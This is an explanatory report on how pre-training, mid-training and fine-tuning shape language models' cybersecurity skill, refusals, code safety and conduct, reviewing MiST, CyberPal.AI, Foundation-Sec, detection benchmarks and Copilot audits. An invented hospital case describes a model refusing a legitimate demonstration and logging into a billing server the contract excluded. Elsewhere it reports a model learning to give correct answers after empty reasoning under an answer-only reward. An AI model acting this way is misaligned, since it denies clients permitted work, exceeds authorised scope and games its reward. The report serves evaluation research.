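# How training data and fine-tuning shape what language models do in cybersecurity

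## How training shapes a model, and what security work asks of it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is usually a word or part of one. It can also read and write source code and, when other software lets it run commands, work through long tasks as an agent. Security teams use these models to look for flaws in software, and attackers use them too. How a model behaves in this work depends heavily on its training data. Two models of the same size can differ in how much security knowledge they contain, how safe their code is, which requests they refuse, and whether they stay within the limits set for them.

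### The stages of training

Most commercial developers publish little about their training, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of the model family described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). This makes the paper a good worked example.

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing. The Olmo 3 base models learned to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including crawled web text and academic papers. The resulting base model can continue text and has absorbed much of the content it was trained on, but it does not consistently answer or refuse questions. If the corpus included vulnerability records and security manuals, later training stages can build on that knowledge.

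Mid-training, which follows pre-training, has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase whose data is more specialised than the pre-training corpus and more plentiful than the final fine-tuning set. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens aimed at code, mathematics and general knowledge. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists reasoning and the handling of long documents among the usual targets. To target security, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026), in *MiST*, collected vulnerability records, catalogues of attack techniques, detection rules and defensive guidance. They had another language model rewrite this material as textbook chapters, short questions with answers, and explanations, then trained on the result before fine-tuning.

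*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "fine-tuning" broadly, for any later update to a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that fits it to a particular use. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind, the model trains on example requests paired with the answers it should give. Many developers then add preference tuning. Its training data consists of pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026).

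In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. The score can come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from a fixed rule. Fixed rules work well in security because a program can often check the result. For instance, Ovadia and colleagues could automatically score attempts to match a vulnerability record to the right class of weakness.

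The later training stages have a customary order, but developers don't always follow it. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models stage by stage, including one whose developers ran reinforcement learning before preference tuning and a version of Olmo 3 that went from base model to reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning.

Developers do safety training with the same methods as other training, but pick the examples, preferences and rewards so that the model declines some requests and handles others with care. It can fail in two ways, which Li and colleagues call under-refusal (answering harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions that a "helpful only" version, with no safeguards, also exists during training.

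Post-training, which follows pre-training and the other base-model stages, can change a model's skill as well as its behaviour. It can take much less time than the earlier stages. For the largest Olmo 3 model, it took about nine days, compared with about 47 for the base-model stages. But heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story on the international scientific report of that name, relays the finding that capability gains come increasingly from post-training. In security, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which the company built from its general model GPT‑5.6 Sol by training it both to develop exploits better and to refuse less. Comparing scores from before and after such training can't by itself separate the change in skill from the change in willingness.

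### The tasks, and why so many cut both ways

A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a system's security; an exploit is a working means of using it. Most of what people ask of a model in this field falls under six tasks:

- Answering knowledge questions, such as which class of weakness a published vulnerability record describes.
- Finding vulnerabilities. The model reads an image-decoding library and notices that one function never checks how long its input is.
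- Fixing them. It adds the missing check without breaking the pictures that used to load.
- Writing secure code. A developer asks for a login page and doesn't mention security, and the page should still store passwords safely.
- Analysing malware. An analyst supplies a suspicious attachment and wants to know what it would do to a computer.
- Proving a flaw exploitable. In a closed test environment, the model shows that the decoding flaw really would let an outsider read a protected file.

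Skill at one task doesn't guarantee skill at the next, so *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests discovery, demonstration and repair separately, on 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. The gap between demonstrating a flaw and exploiting it is especially wide. An input that crashes a program shows that the program has a flaw, but an exploit has to use that flaw to take control. In *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), publicly available models routinely triggered the crash, but only one of the eight tested ran code of its own choosing, and it did so on a single flaw.

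Exploit development is the standard example of a dual-use task, one that serves both defenders and attackers. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, point out that defenders need exploits to judge how severe a flaw is, decide what to patch first and check that protections work. The same work also makes attacks easier. OpenAI acknowledges in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that defensive and offensive work across the field often rely on the same knowledge and techniques.

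A legitimate test usually differs from a break-in by having the owner's permission, which covers specific systems and actions known as the authorised scope. A model generally can't verify this from the request, so developers set rules by type of task. Anthropic sorts requests into three groups. It blocks work that is almost always harmful, such as building computer worms, and by default it also blocks "high risk dual use" work such as exploit development. It allows vulnerability detection, where benign uses are common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* makes a similar distinction, treating code review, malware analysis and patch validation as everyday work and penetration testing (simulated attacks on a client's systems) as more sensitive. Both companies let vetted professionals apply for broader access. Any such rules will block some honest testers and allow some people to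 analyse code for malicious purposes.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

Skill is whether a model can do a security task when it tries. Code safety is whether the code it writes, usually for purposes unrelated to security, is free of vulnerabilities. Willingness is which requests it agrees to. Conduct is how it behaves as an agent, above all whether it stays within its authorised scope.

An invented case shows how far these can diverge. A hospital hires a firm to test its appointment system, and the firm gives the work to a model that scored 90% on a security exam. The model finds a real flaw within the hour. Its patch closes that flaw but also starts saving patients' passwords as plain text. When the hospital's engineers ask for a demonstration of the original flaw, the model refuses. Later, looking for more evidence, it logs in to a billing server that the contract excluded. The model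 is highly skilled, but it writes unsafe code, refuses a request it should have helped with, and behaves in a way that would end the contract.

Training can also change one outcome without changing another. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing texts about biological threats from pre-training data durably removed the knowledge, but filtering out harmful material in general didn't durably stop models from attempting to comply with harmful requests. Security may behave differently, since so much of its knowledge is ordinary programming, but the result is a reason not to infer a model's willingness from its skill score, or the reverse.

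### Trained refusals and system-level safeguards

A request may fail because the model was trained to refuse it or because of a system-level safeguard, a separate filter or monitor that can block a request regardless of how the model would have answered. The user sees only that the request failed. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. The developer's filter runs on the developer's servers, so it isn't included in the download.

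Wang and colleagues could study the two layers separately because developers had switched off their filters for the main experiments. When asked to develop exploits for 898 vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT‑5.4 refused 36 times and the Chinese model GLM‑5.1 refused 23 times, and these refusals came from training. With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT‑5.5 made no progress towards any exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it took any action.

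*CyberGym* (2025) is a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known flaws from written descriptions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the flaws without safeguards and 1.0% with them, so nearly all the restraint came from the filter. The pattern reversed on a set of more advanced requests, where OpenAI found that lifting the filters raised GPT‑5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%. The refusals there must have come from the model itself. These results don't rank the companies, because the requests and the models differ, but they show that a score is hard to interpret unless the tester says which layers of protection were on.

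*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) notes that refusal training and output filters restrict what a model produces but leave its underlying capability intact. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also distinguishes the capability a user encounters from the model's underlying capability. It treats dual-use knowledge as a hard case for pre-training filters because what matters is often who gets to use that knowledge.

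### The measures

| Measure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The share of all answers that are right. |
| F1 score | A balance between precision (how many of the flagged items are truly flawed) and recall (how many of the flawed items the model flagged). |
| Completion rate | The share of requests that a model carries out instead of declining. It measures willingness. |
| Capture-the-flag challenge | A practice hacking puzzle; finding a hidden string proves that the player solved it. |
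| CyberGym | 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 projects. The model gets a description and the code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. |
| ExploitGym | 898 real vulnerabilities. The model starts from a triggering input and must run code it has no right to run, using the intended flaw. |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with credit for each of 16 steps from reaching the faulty code to full control. |
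| OSS-Fuzz evaluation | Anthropic's internal test on about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets no hint about the flaw, and five grades run from a crash to control of the program. |

Accuracy is misleading when flaws are rare, so studies of flaw detection often report F1. If 50 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, a model that calls every function safe is 95% accurate but finds no flaws. A second model that flags 60 functions, 30 of them correctly, is also 95% accurate. Half of its flags are correct, so its precision is 0.5, and it finds 30 of the 50 vulnerable functions, so its recall is 0.6. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, which is about 0.55 for the second model and zero for the first.

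*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that scores on different benchmarks form no common scale and don't estimate the risk of real attacks. For example, the main ExploitGym results come from programs with standard defences turned off, while ExploitBench leaves them on. Scores also go out of date quickly. The best systems solved about 20% of CyberGym in June 2025, and eleven months later Anthropic reported 83.1% for its Claude Mythos Preview.

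A low score doesn't always mean low skill. On ExploitGym, refusing and giving up both count as failures. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, partly because the newer model often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable. The software around a model also affects its score. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT‑5.5 achieved its one full exploit only inside OpenAI's own command-line tool, and fell a step short in the plain setup that every model shared.

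### Isolating the effect of training data

To attribute a change in behaviour to training data, a researcher would want to take two copies of the same model, train them on data that differs in only one way, treat them identically afterwards, and compare them on held-out tests, whose answers appear in neither training set.

Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on the same 16 billion tokens of general text and code, with or without about 40 million tokens of cybersecurity papers. They could therefore trace a difference in security knowledge to those papers. But they measured how well a model predicts unseen text from the field, which is very different from finding a flaw in a program.

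In a test closer to practice, Ovadia and colleagues trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter base model on their rewritten security material and another on roughly twice as much raw security text, then gave both the same supervised fine-tuning. The copy trained on rewritten material scored higher on nearly every benchmark. But the raw corpus also drew on an additional collection of documents, so the two copies' training data differed in form, amount and content.

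Keeping test material out of training data is difficult in security because benchmarks and training sets often draw on the same public vulnerability records. Ovadia and colleagues removed records they knew overlapped, avoided the tests' multiple-choice format, and dropped any training sample that shared a run of thirteen words with a benchmark. They acknowledge that paraphrased answers could still have remained in the training data.

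Outsiders can't establish what changed in a commercial model. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes the training data of Claude Haiku 5.5 as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data, but doesn't specify how much of it concerned security. Open-weight models often come without these details too. Ettinger and colleagues point to cases where test questions had probably leaked into undisclosed training data, so reinforcement learning appeared to work equally well with meaningless rewards. Their own release lets researchers check for leaks like these, and a few other model families are similarly open, but none of the seven models that Wang and colleagues ran on ExploitGym comes from a family this open.

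## Experiments that add security data to raise a model's skill

Researchers measure how security data affects a model's skill by training the model on it and testing for a change. Most of these experiments use open-weight models of about eight billion parameters, which a small team can afford to retrain, and nearly all report higher scores. It is harder to tell how much of the increase comes from the security data, and whether the higher scores would help anyone defend a computer.

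### MiST

The best documented of these experiments is MiST, which Ovadia and colleagues at the company Dream published in September 2026. They started from a small seed corpus of 219,661 expert-vetted documents, totaling 64.7 million tokens. Olmo 3's pre-training used about 90,000 times as much text. Seven in ten of the documents were vulnerability records, which averaged 152 tokens each. The rest included threat reports, government standards, and Wikipedia articles, which were used only for terminology and history.

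A 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family then expanded this seed into about 936 million tokens, fourteen times its original size. Each request included the source document so that the model would rewrite facts from the text instead of relying on recall. By volume, about two-thirds of the new text was textbook-style material and a fifth was paraphrases. The rest was short questions and explanations of severity scores and weakness classes. The same Qwen model graded each piece, and the team discarded any that scored below 8 out of 10. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that a grader from the same model family as the generator may miss the kinds of errors the generator makes.

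After mid-training on this text, the team did supervised fine-tuning on 2.2 million examples, about 308,000 of them security conversations and the rest general instructions. A final round of preference tuning used only general data. They made two models this way. MiST-8B started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, and MiST-32B started from a post-trained version of Qwen3-32B because no base version was public.

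The paper reports that mean accuracy over thirteen security tests rose from 48.6 for the 8B Qwen model to 61.7 for the finished MiST model, a gain of 13.1 points, or 27.0% of the starting score. For the 32B model, it rose from 54.6 to 63.2, a gain of 8.6 points, or 15.8%.

MiST-8B beat the untrained 32B model by 7.1 points with a quarter of the parameters. The 32B model stayed slightly ahead on four tests: two broad security exams, a true-or-false test about vulnerability records, and one version of a flaw-detection test. MiST-8B's largest lead was in identifying which known attack techniques appear in a description, where it scored 57.3% and the 32B model scored 26.0%.

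That one task also contributes 3.7 points of the 13.1-point mean gain, because Qwen3-8B's score on it rose from 9.4% to 57.3%. The mean gain over the other twelve tests is still large, at about 10 points.

### Which stage produced the gain

Ovadia and colleagues retrained the 8B model with parts of the process left out, and scored each version on the same thirteen tests.

| Version of the 8B model | Mean score |
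| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B as Alibaba released it | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 57.6 |
| Mid-training on paraphrases only, then fine-tuning | 60.3 |
| Full mid-training, then fine-tuning | 62.4 |
| Full mid-training, fine-tuning and preference tuning | 61.7 |

The models that scored 57.6 and 62.4 had the same base and the same fine-tuning, so the 4.8-point difference between them comes from the mid-training, whose text was 96% security material.

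The larger step, from 48.6 to 57.6, is harder to interpret because it compares two models post-trained separately from the same base model. Alibaba trained the released Qwen3-8B, and Ovadia and colleagues trained MiST-8B. About three-quarters of the MiST-8B fine-tuning data, by volume, was general instructions. A version trained on the general instructions alone would have shown how much the security conversations added, but the reported comparisons don't include one. We can therefore firmly attribute only about a third of the improvement to added security text. The rest combines the effects of the security conversations, the general instructions and other differences in post-training.

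The kind of text seems to have mattered more than the amount. Removing any one of the four kinds from mid-training lowered the mean score by 1.4 to 2.8 points. The largest drop came from removing explanations of severity scores and weakness classes, which made up only 7.5% of the tokens. Removing the textbook material, which made up 63%, lowered the mean by 2.0 points. Differences this small may partly reflect chance variation between training runs, but they don't support the idea that the amount of text alone drives the gain.

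Starting from the post-trained Qwen3-8B instead of the base version also lowered the score after fine-tuning by 1.8 points. MiST-32B had to start from a post-trained model, which puts it at a slight disadvantage in the comparison with the smaller model.

Specialising in security did not visibly harm the models in other areas. The 8B model's mean score on four general tests of science, arithmetic, knowledge and instruction-following rose from 82.5 to 85.8. When tested with requests for help with attacks, it responded safely 85.3% of the time, up from 75.8%. Ovadia and colleagues call this safety test preliminary, and it didn't cover long conversations or tool use.

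### Other specialist models

Levi, Allouche and colleagues at IBM had already tried fine-tuning alone in *CyberPal.AI*. They wrote rules for turning structured security sources into questions and answers. One source was MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It records which techniques each piece of malware uses and which goal each technique serves, so a simple program can follow those links and write out a chain of reasoning from malware to goal. The rules produced about 153,000 examples, and language models generated another 250,000 from them. The team then fine-tuned three models from the Mistral, Llama and Phi families.

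Levi and colleagues tested the three CyberPal.AI models on two kinds of material. On tests built from the same sources as the training data, but from documents held out of training, the models gained between 17 and 24 points on average. On seven public security tests, they gained between 9 and 10.5. The gains were therefore roughly half as large when the test no longer matched the form of the training. On one of the tasks the researchers built, deciding whether two catalogue entries are related, the Mistral model went from 52% to 98%. With two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, so the model had learned the task almost from nothing, but it is less clear that anyone would need this skill outside the test.

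Cisco instead trained its Foundation-Sec models on a large amount of raw text. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, collected 4 terabytes of web material and filtered it down to 5.1 billion tokens. They built the corpus from scratch because the filters behind popular web datasets discard useful security text. For example, an automatic filter can misclassify a vulnerability record full of code and abbreviations as non-English. This may be one reason general models have gaps that added security data can fill.

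They then continued pre-training Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight base model from Meta. Its accuracy rose from 63.0% to 72.0% at matching a vulnerability record to its class of weakness, and from 62.3% to 66.2% on multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence. On two broader security exams, its score stayed at 84.8% on CyberMetric and fell from 73.5% to 72.3% on SecBench. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 2.4 points.

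Cisco later added a reasoning version, described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned the Foundation-Sec base model on about two million worked examples, more than a quarter of them about security, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They give the size of the base model's security text as 8 billion tokens, not 5.1 billion, and don't explain the difference. Because the reinforcement learning reward covered only the final answer, the model learned to give correct answers after empty or meaningless reasoning. The team stopped this by adding a penalty.

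| Model | Security data | Training stage | Gain over a baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberPal.AI (three models) | About 400,000 instructions built from catalogues, detection rules and reports | Supervised fine-tuning | 17 to 24 points on its own tests; 9 to 10.5 on public tests |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 5.1 billion tokens of filtered web text | Continued pre-training | 9.0 and 3.9 points on two threat-intelligence tests; 0 and −1.2 on two broad exams |
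| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Over a quarter of about 2 million worked examples, on top of the text above | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Between −2.4 and +35.9 points on ten tests, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| MiST-8B | 936 million tokens rewritten from 64.7 million, plus 308,000 conversations | Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning | 13.1 points on average over thirteen tests |
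| MiST-32B | The same | The same | 8.6 points on average over thirteen tests |

The gains in the last column can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different tests and baselines. The Foundation-Sec and MiST models both improve most on tasks that involve public catalogues, such as classifying a vulnerability record or naming an attack technique, and little or not at all on broad exams. Primus, a collection of security datasets and models from the company Trend Micro, fits the same pattern. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) cites Trend Micro's figure of a 15.88-point gain in an aggregate score. But when Yang and colleagues compared a Primus chat model with the Llama model of the same size, the Primus model scored 13.4 points higher on classifying older vulnerability records, 7.7 points higher on newer ones, and no more than 1.3 points higher on any of the other eight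 tests. CyberPal.AI is an exception. Levi and colleagues report gains of 13 to 26 points on assessment questions for CISSP, a broad professional qualification, though less than 4 points on CyberMetric.

Ovadia and colleagues ran eight other security-trained models through their thirteen tests, which makes the scores more comparable. Foundation-Sec's chat version averaged 53.5, the 70-billion-parameter Primus model 56.5, and a newer 20-billion-parameter CyberPal model 58.5. Five of the eight scored below Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model. The choice of starting model can matter more than the security training, particularly when the starting model is older.

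### Detecting flaws in code

Detecting whether a function has a vulnerability is a different task from naming the class of a known one. Researchers usually fine-tune models for detection on functions from open-source projects and take the labels from the projects' history. When a change fixed a vulnerability, they label the old version of the function vulnerable and the new version safe.

These labels are often wrong, because a change that fixes a flaw may also tidy up several harmless functions. The same function can also appear in both the training set and the test set. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) reports that 18.9% of test samples in earlier data had leaked from the training set. To address both problems, the paper introduced PrimeVul, a dataset that removes duplicates, tightens the labels, splits the code by date, and matches vulnerable functions with their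 patched versions. It also introduced a stricter measure, the share of flaws a model misses when it may raise false alarms on at most 0.5% of safe functions.

Test items duplicated in the training data can account for most of a model's reported accuracy. Yadav and Wilson, in *R+R*, re-examined VulRepair, a model that repairs vulnerable code and had a reported accuracy of 44%. When they removed copies of the test items from its training data, accuracy fell to 9% on average. Testing on only a small part of a project can also inflate scores. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that detectors with reported scores of up to 99% performed much worse on entire codebases than on the changes that fixed flaws.

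Even with clean data, a model might learn to recognise the sort of code in which flaws occur without learning to recognise the flaws. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, call this the semantic trap, and built two datasets to detect it. They merged PrimeVul with two other collections of C and C++ functions, then combined one set of 24,747 vulnerable functions with two different sets of safe ones:

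- V2P, for "vulnerable to patch", adds 19,418 patched versions of vulnerable functions. Suppose a function copies a row of an image without checking its length. The patched version is the same function with the check added.
- V2N, for "vulnerable to normal", adds 19,418 unrelated functions. The image-copying function might now sit beside one that formats dates.

A model can do well on V2N by learning that code that copies memory is often vulnerable. That shortcut fails on V2P because both versions of the code copy memory. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, without splitting related functions between the training and test sets. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to answer without written reasoning, reached an F1 score of 83.65% on V2N and 66.06% on V2P.

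The drop in F1 from 84 to 66 is worse than a partial loss of skill, because Qwen3-8B's 66.06% is slightly below what a program would score on a balanced test set by answering "vulnerable" every time. Half of that program's flags would be correct, so its precision would be 0.5, and it would find every flaw, so its recall would be 1. Its F1 would then be 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or 66.7%.

The V2P dataset has more vulnerable functions than patched ones, and the accuracy and error rates that Huang and colleagues report imply that about 57% of the test functions were vulnerable. A program that labeled every function vulnerable without reading the code would have an F1 of about 73% on this test set. A fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters scored about seven points lower.

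The model still had a small but real ability to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones. It flagged 72% of the vulnerable functions and 62% of the patched ones, a gap of ten points, whereas a model with no such ability would flag both at the same rate. On V2N the corresponding rates were 84% and 23%, a gap of more than sixty points. These gaps show what the fine-tuning achieved better than F1 does.

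F1 can even rank a worse detector above a better one. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on V2N and tested it on V2P, it flagged 97% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the patched ones. Its F1 was 72.69%, close to the score it would have got by flagging every function. The model trained on V2P was better at telling patched from vulnerable code but had a lower F1.

The same problem affects their before-and-after comparison. Qwen3-8B can reason step by step before any fine-tuning, so they compared it with a copy fine-tuned to reason about vulnerabilities. F1 on V2P rose from 38.43% to 54.33%, but precision barely changed, from 60.39% to 60.49%, so the fine-tuned model's warnings were no more trustworthy than before. It found more flaws mainly because it flagged more code.

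Models that reasoned in writing before answering were less affected by superficial changes to the code. Huang and colleagues altered the test functions in ways that do not change their behaviour, such as renaming a variable, adding a comment or inserting code that never runs. Models that answered directly lost between 3.9 and 7.2 points of F1, while those that reasoned first mostly lost no more than 1.1. The reasoning models also raised fewer false alarms, but they missed more flaws, and an automated review of their explanations found cases where they misread the order in which code runs or invented the behaviour of library functions.

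In a further test with strictly matched pairs, the models that answered directly did better when the patch had changed more of the code. Qwen3-8B was 54% accurate on nearly identical pairs and 64% accurate on the most different ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Huang and colleagues caution that the correlation is weak and that human experts also find one-line fixes harder to spot.

Incorrect labels could also explain the poor V2P scores. Huang and colleagues chose their three collections partly because the PrimeVul study had found more than half the labels in each to be correct, which is a low standard. If many "vulnerable" functions were never vulnerable, even a model that understood the code well couldn't separate them from their patched versions. Some flaws also can't be judged from one function, because the missing check may be in the code that calls it. The study therefore shows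 that a high V2N score is poor evidence of understanding, but the V2P score doesn't measure understanding cleanly either.

MiST's results on PrimeVul support the same conclusion. Ovadia and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model labelled both the vulnerable function and its patched version correctly. Flipping a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right. MiST-8B got 10% when it answered directly and 15% when prompted for steps, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with its reasoning mode off, got 8.4% and 10.1% respectively. A model scores below 25% by giving the same answer to both functions in a pair, so these low scores are what one would expect from models that recognise the kind of code but miss the fix.

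Security mid-training made vulnerability detection easier to teach. After further fine-tuning on PrimeVul's training data, MiST-8B rose from 10.3% to 16.3% on direct answers, while Qwen3-8B rose from 2.2% to 2.8%. The best result, 21.3% from MiST-32B with step-by-step answers, was still below 25%. Training aimed at a narrower part of the problem may do better. *SecCodePRM* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the security of code as it is written outperformed the much larger GPT-OSS-120B at spotting flaws in incomplete code.

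### From test scores to useful defence

Most of the tests behind these gains are multiple-choice, a format that seldom resembles a security analyst's work. The broad exams are also too easy for strong models. *CyberCertBench* (2026) compared eleven models on tests of security knowledge and found that frontier models had perfect or near-perfect scores on a short form of CyberMetric and on the security part of MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Narrower tests were harder. The best model scored 62.4% on questions about the products of one vendor, Fortinet, where a typical pass mark is 80%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed a test on a standard for industrial control systems, which the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed. Newer models than these may well do better, but the results suggest that added data could still help with specific material that the public web covers thinly.

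Scores also depend on how a test is run. Levi and colleagues report 32.6% for Llama 3 8B on an exam called SecEval, while Yang and colleagues report 83.2% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. A small update to the model can't plausibly explain a fifty-point gap, so most of it must come from the choice of questions and the scoring. Yang and colleagues also explain that DeepHat, another security-trained model, scored poorly in their tests partly because it often failed to put its answer on the last line, where the scoring program looked for it.

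MiST's largest single gain was in naming attack techniques, where Qwen3-8B scored 9.4% before training, with its reasoning mode off. When Yang and colleagues let the same untrained model reason, it scored 40.8% on a different, 60-item test of the same skill. The tests are not equivalent, but the difference suggests that part of MiST's gain reflects conditions that lowered the untrained model's score.

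Leakage of test items is a more serious worry in principle. Ovadia and colleagues' filters removed about 3.8% of their training samples, but such filters can miss paraphrases. As a stronger check, Yang and colleagues took an existing test on matching vulnerability records to weakness classes and built a new version in the same way from records published in 2024 and 2025. Their reasoning model's accuracy fell from 75.3% on the old test to 70.4% on the new one, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 53.1% to 47.3%, so their model's lead stayed at 22 or 23 points. If memorised answers had produced the lead, it should have shrunk on records the model hadn't seen. The gain therefore looks real for this task, and sorting new vulnerability records is part of defenders' work.

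The same paper also shows that the gain is narrow. Cisco's reasoning model beat the ordinary Qwen3-8B on five of the ten tests and lost on the other five, including all four broad exams. An organisation that wanted general security knowledge from a model of this size would have done better with a newer general-purpose model.

Models smaller than this have less ability for fine-tuning to build on. *CyberLLM-FINDS 2025* (Iyer, Bobadilla and Iyengar, 2026) fine-tuned Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma on 2,398 questions and answers about ATT&CK, which had to be kept short to fit in the memory of a single graphics card. They report that the model could answer questions in the style of its training but did worse at following instructions and analysing logs. They don't compare the same model's scores before and after fine-tuning, so the study can't show how much the training helped.

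Security-trained models do less well against general frontier models. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since superseded, beat Cisco's reasoning model on eight of Yang and colleagues' ten tests. Cisco's model won the two tests on classifying vulnerability records, by 2.5 points on the old records and 0.3 on the new. On the older records, however, Kassianik and colleagues list a score of 86.1% for Google's SecGemini, a larger system that combines a general model with live threat intelligence, compared with 72.0% for their own base model. Looking up facts that change every week may work better than training a model on them.

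*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues instead that security needs its own foundation models. It tested six frontier models and two specialised ones. Every frontier model had a false-positive rate between 10% and 50% when judging functions, and in tests on running web applications the frontier models found only 4% to 8% of the known flaws. That many false alarms would overwhelm a team that has to check each one by hand. But the improvement the paper reports, to more than 50% detection within families of flaws, came from agents that follow a structured testing method. This result supports building better software around a model, but gives little evidence about whether the model needs different training data.

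Most evidence that language models can find real flaws in whole programs, such as Claude Mythos Preview's score on CyberGym, also comes from general models. Ovadia and colleagues did not test MiST on log analysis, incident triage or long tasks with tools, and say that their results measure knowledge and structured analysis, not readiness for live operations. Developers can combine scale with specialisation, as OpenAI did when it built GPT‑5.6‑Cyber by training one of its general models further.

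Small specialist models can still be useful even if they don't outperform frontier models. Ovadia and colleagues point out that some organisations can't send sensitive data to an outside company and need a model that runs on their own machines. Kassianik and colleagues add that commercial models' safety restrictions can get in the way of legitimate security work. Cisco announced in December 2025 that a Foundation-Sec model was powering a customer feature in Identity Intelligence, a product that monitors who is logging in to an organisation's systems, from where and on which device. A small model may be good enough for that job. Cisco's decision to ship it is evidence that the company is confident in the model, but doesn't show how many intrusions it catches.

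## Audits of the code that models write

People who ask a language model for code often don't mention security, which leaves the security decisions to the model. Ordinary training can lead to poor security decisions in two ways.

One source of flaws in a model's code is the code it learned from in pre-training, since public repositories contain many flaws. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) explains that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot produces the completion that best matches the code before it, which isn't necessarily the best code. If most public examples of a task leave out a safety check, the most likely completion leaves it out too, even if nobody planted bad examples.

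The other is the reward used in later training, which often scores code by whether it works. Suppose a developer asks for a page where customers look up their orders. One version pastes whatever the customer types straight into a database query, and another keeps the typed text separate from the query. Both return the right order to every honest customer, so they pass the same tests and get the same reward, even though the first version lets an attacker read other people's orders.

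Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) attributes the insecure code it finds to both training data and fine-tuning. Veracode, which sells tools for scanning code, audits finished models, so it can measure how often their code is flawed but can't test what caused the flaws.

### The Copilot test of 2021

Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, each designed so that an obvious way of completing it could introduce a particular weakness. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each and discarded any that wouldn't compile. They checked the rest for the weakness with CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, or by hand where CodeQL couldn't check for it. About 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable. In the main set, which covered 18 common weaknesses, the rate was 50% for C programs and 38% for Python programs.

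These figures cover code that Copilot wrote where there was a risk of introducing a weakness, so they don't mean that 40% of all its code was vulnerable. But the researchers counted cautiously, looking only for the weakness each program was meant to test and giving unfinished code the benefit of the doubt. They didn't check whether the code worked.

Some of the results are consistent with Copilot having learned insecure habits from its training data. In one C program that passed a user's input to the operating system, all 21 completions were vulnerable, and Pearce and colleagues suggest that much of the open-source training code has the same flaw. In another program, 11 of 22 completions contained a secret, such as a password, written directly into the code. Only 1 of 22 did after the researchers added lines that loaded the database credentials safely. They theorise that good code tends to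 appear near other good code in the training data, which would explain why Copilot wrote safer code when the file already contained some.

### Rates in 2026

Veracode has tested more than 100 models in the largest industry audit. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that they produced secure code on an average of 56% of tasks, almost the same as a year earlier. Among the 11 models on its July 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 68% and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max last with 50%. Results were best in Python, at 63%, and worst in Java, at 30%. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the rest. Size and specialising in code made almost no difference.

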